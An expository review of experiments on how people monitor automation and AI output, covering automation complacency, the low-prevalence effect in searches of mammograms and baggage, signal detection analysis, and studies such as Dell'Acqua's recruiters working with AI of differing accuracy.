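*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) reports a larger experiment, in which 96 people monitored displays whose automation was 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They detected mostly the same share of failures at each level and looked at the displays about equally. If the catch rate is the same at every level, missed failures fall in proportion to total failures, so people would miss one-sixth as many on the 95% display as on the 70% display. But each participant watched all three displays at once. To monitor the most reliable one less, they would have had to work out which one it was and divide their attention accordingly, which someone who spends a month with one very accurate system doesn't have to do.

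In the same experiment, people overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm draws attention, while a miss leaves the screen looking normal. Two equally reliable systems can therefore differ considerably in how many errors go unnoticed, depending on whether their errors are false alarms or misses.

### Competing tasks

An early experiment by Thackray and Touchstone (1989) found no complacency. People monitored simulated air traffic for conflicts, some of them with a computer aid that failed on a few occasions. Those with the aid detected the conflicts it missed about as well as people who had never had one. But the participants had no other task. Detection was also near-perfect in the gauges-only version of the 1993 experiment, and together the two results suggest that automation harms monitoring most when people have other tasks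 to do.

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the simulation more realistic by having the automation fail only once. Only about half of the people handling all three flight tasks caught the failure, and fewer did when it came late in the session. The percentages are imprecise because each person had only one failure to catch or miss. The late misses may also be partly due to vigilance declining over time rather than to the other tasks.

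The usual explanation for the effect of extra tasks is that people shift their attention to the work they are doing by hand. They can see the target drift when they neglect the joystick, but in most minutes nothing happens when they neglect the gauges. Eye tracking in the experiment by Onnasch and colleagues supports this explanation. Students with the two more reliable alarms looked less at the gauges and more at the tracking task. Students with the least reliable alarm ended up watching the gauges about as much as students who had no alarm.

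Rearranging the screen does not seem to help. In most earlier experiments the automated task sat at the edge of the display, so Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved it to the centre. Their participants still monitored poorly when the automation was 87.5% reliable throughout, and well when its reliability alternated. (There were six people in each condition.)

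In the original experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in tracking or fuel performance between people whose automation had constant reliability and the others. This fits the explanation less well, because if the first group had shifted their attention to those tasks, they should have done them better. Perhaps the benefit was too small to detect with so few participants, or perhaps some of the attention saved on the gauges was not put to use. Which of these is true matters to an employer, because in the second case people miss failures without doing their other tasks any better.

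Overestimating the automation doesn't explain all the misses either. Onnasch and colleagues asked their students how reliable the alarm was. The group whose alarm was 93.75% reliable estimated 87% on average, and the group whose alarm was 87.5% reliable estimated 80%. Both groups underestimated its reliability and still missed 40% to 50% of its failures. Knowing the true reliability would, if anything, have given them less reason to check the alarm.

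In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) told participants in an air traffic control simulation how reliable their automation would be, then made it fail once. Participants were better at detecting the failure if it happened when they expected reliability to be low. An advertised accuracy figure may therefore change how people monitor a system before they have seen it make a mistake.

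### The 70% threshold

Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled 22 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids. According to Onnasch and colleagues' summary, the joint performance of person and aid rose linearly with the aid's reliability. When the aid was less than about 70% reliable, people did worse with it than without it.

This is the broadest laboratory evidence on the opening section's second claim, that more errors escape as accuracy rises, and it suggests the opposite. People may catch a smaller share of a better aid's failures, but on average the person and aid together make fewer mistakes. An average over 22 studies can hide exceptions. The straight line was also fitted only to the reliabilities that experimenters chose, and few experimenters have tested aids that fail once in a thousand times.

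The evidence for the threshold itself is weaker. Onnasch and colleagues set one of their alarms just below it, at 68.75%, and students using that alarm still detected more faults than those without one. They had to watch the gauges as closely as if they had no alarm. Onnasch and colleagues argue that their tracking suffered, but the evidence for this is weak because the group started with the most accurate tracking and finished level with the others.

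Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable for a task with two possible answers. The two better aids improved performance, and the 60% aid did not. Guessing between two answers is right half the time, so a 60% aid is only slightly better than chance. An alarm that catches 60% of engine faults and gives no false alarms is much more useful. The 70% figure does not carry over to a system that drafts contracts, for example, where "70% reliable" might mean that three drafts in ten contain an error somewhere.

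### Automation that does more of the work

The *degree of automation* is how much of a task a system does, from pointing out information to choosing an action and carrying it out. A new version of a product often increases both its degree of automation and its reliability, so people easily mistake the effects of one for those of the other.

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments compared different degrees of automation. The more the automation did, the better performance was while it worked, and the worse people coped when it failed and they had to take over. This trade-off was sharpest where the automation went from analysing a situation to choosing what to do. The meta-analysis ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly, so it doesn't estimate how much performance was lost. Only half of the experiments measured how well people did the main task after a failure.

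In a reply to the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis chose its studies reasonably but doubt that such results predict much about complex workplaces. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. They would rather develop design principles from observations in those workplaces than deduce performance from laboratory trends. Their doubt is fair, because most of the 18 experiments used students, but the losses in a real control room could be either smaller or larger.

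Adding a second layer of automation can help people catch some errors and make them more likely to miss others. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) used an air traffic control simulation to examine automation that highlights aircraft alongside automation that does more of the controller's job. The highlighting could help people catch a failure of the more advanced automation, as long as the highlighting worked. People did worse when both failed, apparently because they had relied on the highlights to show them where to look.

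### Whether complacency is a sound concept

In the 1970s, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System used complacency as a category for incidents. Its coding manual, which Parasuraman and colleagues quote, defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Much of the later dispute is about what counts as "unjustified".

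Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected that missed failures alone do not prove that an operator looked too rarely. In the original experiment, each fault lasted ten seconds. Someone who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds, and noticed any fault present at that moment, would catch a third of them, while someone who glanced every 12 seconds would catch 83%. Those figures almost match the two groups' results, so differences in how often people looked up from the joystick could explain the whole effect.

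The experiment didn't specify how serious a missed fault was or how much effort a glance at the gauges was worth, so it can't show whether checking every 30 seconds was too seldom. The instructions also conflicted. The experimenters told participants to focus on tracking and fuel because the gauges were automated, but also to catch any fault that the automation missed. A participant who missed most of the gauge faults may simply have been following the first instruction.

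Defenders of the concept can answer from the same data. People with the 56.25% system had seven failures to catch every ten minutes, and people with the 87.5% system had two. If catching a third of the failures was right when there were two, it was surely too low when there were seven, since each glance was then far more likely to find one. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in the share they caught. The group with varying reliability also caught most of the failures with no measurable loss on the other tasks, so the other participants could apparently have monitored better without doing much worse elsewhere.

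Neither reply is conclusive. The comparison between two failures and seven again rests on six people at each level. In the varying group, a person who notices that the automation is sometimes good and sometimes bad has an extra reason to look: to find out how well it is working at the moment. Frequent glances might then be right for that group and wasteful for the others.

A better answer is to measure the checking itself. Onnasch and colleagues tracked eye movements partly because Moray and Inagaki had asked for evidence about monitoring strategies, and they concluded that the students with better alarms had adapted appropriately by watching the gauges less. On that reading, the group that missed nearly half of the alarm's failures was not complacent. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, on the other hand, points to experiments that recorded how many of the readings needed for a full verification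 people consulted before accepting an automated diagnosis. People often consulted fewer than that. Full verification is an easier standard to apply than an ideal rate of glancing, but it is also stricter, because it is not always worth the time.

The concept is sound if researchers state a standard for checking and measure operators against it, but most of the early experiments did neither. Their catch rates are still useful, because a missed failure does the same harm whether the operator was careless or had good reason to be looking elsewhere. The reason for the miss matters when choosing a remedy, since an operator who already divides attention well can catch more failures only by neglecting something else.

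### From the simulator to the job

Failures in these simulators are far more common than in most real equipment. At the "high" reliability of the original experiment, the automation missed twelve faults an hour. Even one failure in a half-hour session is frequent compared with cockpit equipment that may work for years without failing. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that complacency could limit performance even with automation between 99% and 100% reliable, and Bailey and Scerbo's results provide some support for this warning. The low-prevalence effect may also make rare failures harder to catch.

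Low stakes probably made participants check less than professionals would. The students in the 2012 alarm experiment took part to meet a course requirement, and ignoring a gauge endangered nobody. A pilot has much stronger reasons to check the gauges and has been trained how to do it. But Parasuraman and Manzey's review reports complacency among experts as well as novices, and finds that simple practice does not overcome it. The experimenters also warned participants that the automation was imperfect, a warning that people at work may never get or may have forgotten.

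For these reasons, 33% and 51% are poor estimates of what a working operator would catch. The comparisons between conditions are more likely to hold in real workplaces, particularly the effect of competing tasks, because most people who oversee automation also have other tasks.

The simulators also resemble supervising a self-steering car more than checking a drafted medical note. A gauge fault disappeared after ten seconds, so anyone who looked away at the wrong moment lost the chance to catch it, and a driver faces much the same problem. A drafted note stays on the screen until the doctor signs it, so a doctor who misses an error either didn't read the passage or read it and saw nothing wrong.

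## Experiments on searching for rare targets

The rarer the targets in a search, the larger the share that people miss. This low-prevalence effect appears even among radiologists reading mammograms, who, like doctors reading drafted notes, can look for as long as necessary and may have nothing else to do. *Prevalence* is the share of images that contain a target. For someone checking an AI's output, the targets are errors, so prevalence is the raw error rate.

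In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), participants looked for tools among other objects in pictures resembling X-rayed luggage, with no time limit. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. But because there were fewer tools to miss, the share of all pictures with an undetected tool fell from 3.5% to 1.6% and then 0.3%.

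### Professional searchers and very rare items

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the effect in a clinic. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists. Even with these, only about 1% of the cases the radiologists read showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 test cases in a laboratory session, knowing that they were in a study. They missed 12% of the cancers, whereas the radiologists in the clinic had missed 30% of the same cancers. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

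The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that readers should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. But false alarms in the laboratory sent nobody for further tests, so readers had less reason to avoid them there, which may explain part of the 18-point gap. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe suggests that rarity could account for about half of the cancers that screening misses, but that estimate holds only if rarity explains most of the gap.

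Airport screeners show the effect too, and drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no significant difference between professionals and novices. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no effect of prevalence in a search for lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy and people made few errors.

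Laboratories can't easily study targets that appear once in a thousand images, because each participant would need to view thousands of images to see a few targets. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, instead used millions of trials from a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted those only 27% of the time. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

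The averages probably don't hold up to the cut-offs, but if they did, an item present in 1% of bags would be missed in 0.08% of all bags, and an item present in 0.14% would be missed in 0.10%. The rarer item would then be missed more often in absolute terms, unlike the tools in the 2005 experiment. The rare and common items were also different objects, so the rare ones may have been harder to recognise, and players had fewer chances to learn what they looked like.

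Particular items were rare in the game, just as particular signs of cancer are rare in mammography. Architectural distortions, one possible sign, appear in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms, about a tenth of the rate of cancer. Similarly, a medical scribe that makes a mistake in one note in ten may get a drug dose wrong in only one note in a thousand.

### A stricter criterion or poorer sensitivity

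Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates two reasons for a lower catch rate. Suppose each output looks more or less wrong to the checker. Wrong outputs look worse on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. (It is not the catch rate, d.) The *criterion* is how wrong an output has to look before the checker calls it an error. A stricter criterion means the checker catches fewer errors but also raises fewer false alarms, while lower sensitivity leads to more misses, more false alarms, or both.

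Take a checker with a d′ of 2, and suppose that missing an error does nine times as much harm as flagging a correct output. If both groups of impressions follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the criterion that does the least harm, measured from the average correct output, is

d′/2 + ln[(1 − e) / (9 × e)] / d′.

This is 1 standard deviation when 10% of outputs are wrong, and 2.2 when 1% are. The table gives the results for 10,000 outputs.

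| Raw error rate and criterion | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, criterion at 1 | 841 | 159 | 1,428 |
| 1%, criterion still at 1 | 84 | 16 | 1,571 |
| 1%, criterion moved to 2.2 | 42 | 58 | 138 |

In the last row, the checker can still tell wrong outputs from right ones as well as before, but the catch rate has dropped from 84% to 42%. With the new criterion, the checker misses 42 more errors than with the old one and raises 1,433 fewer false alarms. Returning to the old criterion would be better only if a missed error did more than about 34 times as much harm as a false alarm.

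We can do the same calculation roughly for the mammograms. Radiologists flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory. Three or four women in every 1,000 screened have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. If the figure is three, reading 10,000 mammograms as the clinic did would miss about five more cancers than reading them as the laboratory group did, but would spare about 700 healthy women a recall. The clinic's results are better only if a missed cancer does less harm than about 130 unnecessary recalls. The figure of 130 is very uncertain, because the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant and the test cases were not a typical sample.

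Across their 62 comparisons, Caruso and colleagues found a large average shift of 1.8 standard deviations towards a stricter criterion when targets were rare. They found no reliable change in sensitivity (0.13 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37). The true shift in criterion may be smaller, since small studies reported the largest shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Prevalence was between 2% and 5% in most of the low-prevalence conditions. Few were below 1%, which is how rare the errors of a very accurate AI would be.

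So a stricter criterion may be a good response to rarity, but that doesn't mean people choose it by weighing the consequences. Wolfe writes in Scientific American that people have little voluntary control over the effect, and that telling yourself the target is important won't remove it. Someone whose criterion depends only on prevalence will be too strict when a miss would be exceptionally harmful.

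Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Some experiments without feedback found no shift, and in some sorting tasks without it, people did the reverse, counting more borderline cases as members of a category once it became rare. Many people who review AI output seldom learn whether they were right to approve it, so the shift may be smaller for them than laboratory results suggest.

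People can miss rare targets even without feedback, however, if they already know that the targets are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified blood cells as cancerous or not. The experimenters told them the proportion of cancerous cells before each block and gave no feedback during the main part. When the proportion was 10%, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Majority votes among seven students missed even more, because all seven were biased towards answering "not cancerous". By the same logic, a second reviewer of an AI's work adds less protection than one might hope if both reviewers expect hardly any errors.

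### Stopping early and losing attention

People can also miss a target because they never look at it. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, more than a third of the cancers that radiologists miss are in places they never looked at directly. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on X-rayed baggage, reports that as targets become rarer, people look at fewer objects per bag and decide sooner that a bag is clear. Many researchers explain this by saying that rarity lowers the *quitting threshold*, the point at which a searcher gives up and answers "nothing there".

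Early stopping is easy to mistake for a stricter criterion because both lead people to find fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms. The radiologists found 88% of the cancers in the laboratory and 70% in the clinic. A stricter criterion alone should have reduced false alarms from 27% to about 10%, but they fell only to 20%. Examining only about four-fifths of each image would produce roughly the observed change in both rates. However, with only 50 cases of each kind, the difference between the predicted 10% and the observed 20% could be due to chance.

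Other experiments suggest that early stopping is not the main cause. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect. Making people respond more slowly did not help, nor did having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, but they also increased false alarms, as a looser criterion for reporting a target would. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* also rejects early stopping as the explanation for moving displays.

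A newer explanation is that people's minds wander when there is little to find. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of displays. After one in four trials, they asked whether the person had just been thinking about something else. People's minds wandered more when targets were rare, and they missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In most of the statistical comparisons, prevalence explained little once the researchers accounted for mind wandering.

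Dewis and colleagues still think that prevalence has some direct effect, because the margins were often small and two decades of research suggest it does. They also didn't control when people's minds wandered, and people who suspected they had made a mistake may have been more willing to report mind wandering. People whose minds had wandered took longer to decide that a display had no target, so a longer reading time doesn't necessarily mean more care.

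What could help depends on why the person misses errors. Someone with a strict criterion, who flags only clear errors, will catch more if persuaded to flag doubtful cases, but will also raise more false alarms. Someone who stopped halfway needs to read the rest, and flagging more of what they did read would mostly add false alarms. Someone who reads everything but cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones needs better evidence or more knowledge of the subject.

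### From images to AI output

Miss rates from these visual search experiments are a poor guide to how many false claims a reviewer would let through, because the target is in plain view and someone who looks straight at it can usually recognise it. Some AI errors are like that, such as the wrong name at the top of a letter. But an invented citation looks the same as a real one until somebody looks it up, and a bug in a program may show only with a particular input. On a first reading, a checker's sensitivity to such errors is close to zero, and the only way to raise it is to investigate. Rarity then matters mainly because it makes each investigation less likely to find an error.

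The search experiments also change how often targets appear while keeping the targets the same, whereas a better AI usually makes different errors as well as fewer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) examined whether language models' explanations of their answers help people judge whether the answers are correct. Across seven models and five benchmarks, further training and larger models greatly improved accuracy, but the explanations became no more useful for judging the answers, and sometimes less useful, particularly when the answer was wrong.

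To separate the effect of rarer errors from that of subtler ones, an experiment would have to vary how often an AI is wrong, keep its errors equally hard to spot, and measure the share that people catch. Few experiments do this. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) comes close. Its 577 participants used an AI that made errors on 10%, 30% or 50% of easier or harder diagram tasks, but the study measured how much they relied on the AI rather than the share of its errors they caught.

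In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) changed how accurate people believed an AI was while keeping its errors the same. They asked 94 students whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, with advice from a face-recognition system that was right about 93% of the time. When students were told the system was 70% accurate instead of 95%, their odds of answering correctly were about 44% higher where the advice was wrong and 17% lower where it was right. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. A shift of criterion would produce this pattern, because students who distrust the AI would reject more of its wrong answers and more of its correct ones. The estimate for wrong advice is rough, since each student saw only three or four wrong recommendations under each description.

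The effort required to report an error also matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review emissions figures presented as an AI's readings of company reports. Those who had to correct each figure they flagged as wrong accepted more wrong figures. They may have wanted stronger evidence before taking on the extra work, or they may have looked less carefully.

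In the closest demonstration of reduced searching, Lijo had a language model check AI-written briefs, each containing nine figures, against company filings. The model let no wrong figures through when it was told the true error rate. When it was told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with at least one wrong figure. Lijo attributes the whole difference to reduced effort. The experiment used a single model with the costs of checking and of errors written into its prompt, so people might respond less strongly to the same information.

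## Experiments in which people work with more or less accurate AI

An experimenter can test whether people check a better AI less by randomly giving some people a more accurate AI than others and measuring how closely each group looks at the output. Dell'Acqua did this with 181 professional recruiters to test the prediction that people and AI can make worse decisions together when the AI is more accurate.

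### A field experiment with recruiters

The recruiters were freelancers with at least a year's experience in hiring. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided which candidates to interview, judging mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an OECD survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters received an hour's pay at their usual rate, which averaged about $40, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

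All recruiters judged the first four applications without AI. For the next eight, three of the four groups had recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85%, or always, depending on the group. Recruiters in these groups read in their instructions how accurate their AI was ("more than 99%" for the perfect one). After each of these twelve applications, recruiters learned whether they had been right. The main analysis uses the remaining 32 applications, on which recruiters got no feedback. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, leaving 162 recruiters and 5,184 decisions.

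Each AI group's figure below is the average of the group without AI plus the estimated effect of that group's AI, adjusted for the recruiters' backgrounds.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy score, 1 to 10 | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
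| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

The clearest difference was that recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI (p < 0.01). Recruiters had to click to open each part of an application, and those with the 75% AI did not click significantly more (p = 0.29). So they probably spent the extra time thinking about the same information, although a page timer also counts time spent away from the screen.

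Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, and opened about as much of it. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent longer than those with no AI. The paper's title, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, does not quite fit these results, because the better AI did not significantly reduce how much people looked at the applications.

The recruiters with the weaker AI probably took longer because they looked more carefully in general, not just because they had more disagreements with it to settle. They disagreed with it on only 21 more applications in every hundred. To account for the whole difference in time, each extra disagreement would have had to take about 55 seconds, nearly three times as long as an average application took without AI.

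The group with the weaker AI made only slightly better interview decisions (75.4% against 74.4%), and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The data are compatible with that group being anywhere from about four percentage points better to about two points worse.

The evidence for a difference is stronger on the ten-point score (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with further adjustments), which also takes into account how confident recruiters were. A confident right decision scores 10, a hesitant right one 6, a hesitant wrong one 5 and a confident wrong one 1. People can therefore score higher by better judging when they are right, without making better decisions, which doesn't help an employer who sees only a yes or a no.

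Another analysis estimates that following the 85% AI more often lowered this score, though the estimate is significant only at the 10% level. It uses the group a recruiter was in to isolate the effect of following the AI. This method is valid only if the group affected scores solely through how often recruiters followed the AI, but the two groups also received recommendations of different quality.

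Dell'Acqua finds that the weaker AI's advantage came from experienced recruiters. Among the 113 who reported considerable hiring experience, the 75% AI raised the share of right decisions by 3.1 points and the 85% AI by 1.0. Among the other 49, the gains were 0.4 and 2.5 points. Experienced recruiters also gained less from the perfect AI (10.9 points against 16.8), because they overruled it more. Recruiters who had used AI in hiring before spent 16 seconds longer with the 75% AI than with none, while the others spent 7 seconds longer. These comparisons are weak evidence, because each experimental group had only about a dozen less experienced recruiters and the differences between the two imperfect AIs are small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate.

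### How many of the AI's errors the recruiters caught

The paper does not report catch rates, but its averages are enough to estimate them. A recruiter decides correctly either by following a right recommendation or by rejecting a wrong one. Let A be the share of right decisions and F the share of recommendations followed. Both include the right recommendations that recruiters followed. A also includes the errors they caught, e × d, and F the errors they missed, e × (1 − d). Subtracting gives A − F = e × (2d − 1), so

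d = ½ × [1 + (A − F) / e].

The recruiters caught about 52% of the errors made by the 85% accurate AI and about 95% of those made by the 75% accurate AI. By these estimates, more errors escaped with the better AI, about seven of its 15 in every hundred applications, compared with one or two of the weaker AI's 25. The recruiters still made about the same number of wrong decisions with either AI, because they overruled about 23 right recommendations per hundred applications from the weaker AI and 18 from the better one.

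Closer checking is unlikely to explain all of that gap. Recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time, so they could hardly have caught 95% of a typical set of errors. The weaker AI probably made many of its mistakes on applications that recruiters found easy to judge. The agreement rate also suggests this. If recruiters had ignored the AI, which was 75% accurate, and had been right 72% of the time both when it was right and when it was wrong, they would have agreed with it on 61% of applications. They agreed with it on 53%.

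The recruiters with the perfect AI overruled it on 15% of applications, even though their instructions said it was almost always right. They were about as accurate as the 85%-accurate AI would have been on its own.

### Collins's criticism

Jason Collins (2024) argues in *Human-AI collaboration* that the effect on decisions is too small to support the conclusions people have drawn from it. Recruiters with a high-quality AI made slightly more correct decisions than those without AI, and only one point fewer than those with a low-quality AI. Collins quotes a passage in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* that instead describes them as deciding worse than both groups.

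Collins also points out that the 85% AI would have scored more than ten percentage points higher alone, and concludes that recruiters should not be making simple predictions of this kind. It is therefore doubtful that inattention was the recruiters' main problem. By the estimates above, in every hundred applications they caught about eight of the AI's errors but overruled 18 correct recommendations. More attention would have helped only if it had made them better at telling which recommendations were wrong, and being more willing to overrule the AI in general would have made their decisions worse.

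The two AIs also came with different descriptions. People were told that the better one had performed "very well", had made "a few mistakes" and was right in the "vast majority" of cases. They were told that the weaker one had performed "well", had made "some mistakes" and was right in the "large majority". Any of these phrases could have changed how people behaved, and Collins suspects that the figures of 85% and 75% had no effect.

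Experience probably did little to show the recruiters whether they had the better or the weaker AI. In the eight practice applications, the better AI would make about one mistake on average and the weaker one about two. So what the recruiters had read about their AI must have mattered a good deal. Stated accuracy can have an effect, as Kokje and colleagues found when they described the same face-recognition system as 70% or 95% accurate, but that gap is much larger than the ten points between the recruiters' AIs.

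How much the confound matters depends on how the result is used. A company that buys a better AI will probably also hear it praised more, so it should expect roughly the combined effect of accuracy and description. A company hoping to keep its staff alert by describing the AI more soberly would need to know which part of the description mattered.

Collins expects that the difference in accuracy would not replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. This optimism seems justified for time, but not for effort as measured by clicks. The difference in how often recruiters followed the AI also looks solid. Some of it would appear even if recruiters ignored both AIs, because they would still agree more often with the more accurate one. But if the AIs' errors were unrelated to the recruiters' own, this would explain only about 4 or 5 of the 21 points.

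### Other comparisons of better and worse AI

*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* reports a study of doctors using conversational AI for diagnosis. Doctors with the more reliable AI trusted it more and made significantly more accurate diagnoses. With some ways of explaining the AI's advice, doctors took longer when the AI was unreliable, possibly because they were checking more or because bad advice is confusing.

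People can also react too weakly to differences in accuracy. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants watched an AI tool attempt ten tasks, then bid for the chance to use it themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Those who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, compared with 24 cents after three errors and 21 cents after five. If success had depended only on the error rate they had seen, someone indifferent to risk would have bid 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents rather than 6. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so doubts about their own ability may have held all the bids down. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams also made no significant difference.

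In the online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people put in less effort when the AI was confident, but they also gave its predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgement. So people can look less carefully at an AI's output and still overrule it too often, as the recruiters with the perfect AI did.

Dell'Acqua also cites a study of restaurant inspections by Edward Glaeser and colleagues, in which using an algorithm helped but a more sophisticated one brought no further benefit. This could be because inspectors relaxed as the algorithm improved, or because they paid little attention to either version.

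If people could tell which outputs needed checking, they could check fewer and still catch most of the errors. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) measured how often people verified a language model's answers by following links or searching the web. With an ordinary display, they did not verify wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. When the display showed how uncertain the model was about each answer as a whole, 51% reported searching the web for wrong answers and 40% for right ones. For errors that only a search can reveal, people who check answers at random will catch at most the same share of errors as the share of answers they check. If they halve their searches, they will catch about half as many of these errors.

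### Errors after a run of good advice

In some experiments, everyone uses an AI that is reliable at first and then starts making mistakes. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing findings in breast images. A supposed AI suggested the right category for the first ten mammograms and the wrong one for 12 of the next 40.

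Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%, and for very experienced ones 82.3% and 45.5%. The last group had only five people.

The study did not vary the AI's accuracy, so it can't show whether radiologists would have been more careful if they had seen a few errors among the first ten cases. It also can't show how many of the 12 mammograms they would have misjudged without any suggestion. The 19.8% figure may understate how often readers rejected a wrong suggestion, because a reader could reject the suggested category and then choose another wrong one. Relying on the AI was also reasonable at first, because a system that is right 70% of the time, as this one was in the second set, has only about a 3% chance of getting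 its first ten answers right.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. Average reading time fell during the session, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Either growing trust in the AI or practice with the software could explain the drop.

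A later eye-tracking study measured checking more directly. Sánchez describes how ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cases without AI. They also looked at these cancers less often and for less time when using the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This is good evidence that people search less when an AI has marked nothing, but the study did not compare more accurate AI with less accurate AI.

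Experience protected readers from the AI's errors more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine people reading brain scans. On scans where the AI flagged an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 63% of cases unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable both times. Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings. Perhaps experience helped more here because an experienced reader can recognise a harmless blood vessel at a glance, whereas the right BI-RADS category in breast imaging is often a matter of degree.

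*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) had participants answer questions about videos with the help of an AI assistant. For one group, the experimenters secretly replaced the assistant in the third round with one that gave wrong answers. Participants who had not watched the relevant part of the video then got about 20% of the questions right, and were as confident as before. Those who had watched it scored only 5 to 9 percentage points lower than people with no AI. Participants chose whether to watch, so those who did may have been more careful people who would have done better anyway. Still, participants seem to have missed most of the AI's errors because they had not watched the relevant part of the video.

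The most recent of these experiments also tested whether people notice when an AI becomes less accurate. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Most were physicians, and more than a third were final-year medical students. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but it was right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

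Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of its errors there. Half the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the accuracy of those first answers did not fall significantly, so the loss came mainly from following bad advice. Only six of the 48 participants reported noticing the decline without being asked directly, and 18 did when asked.

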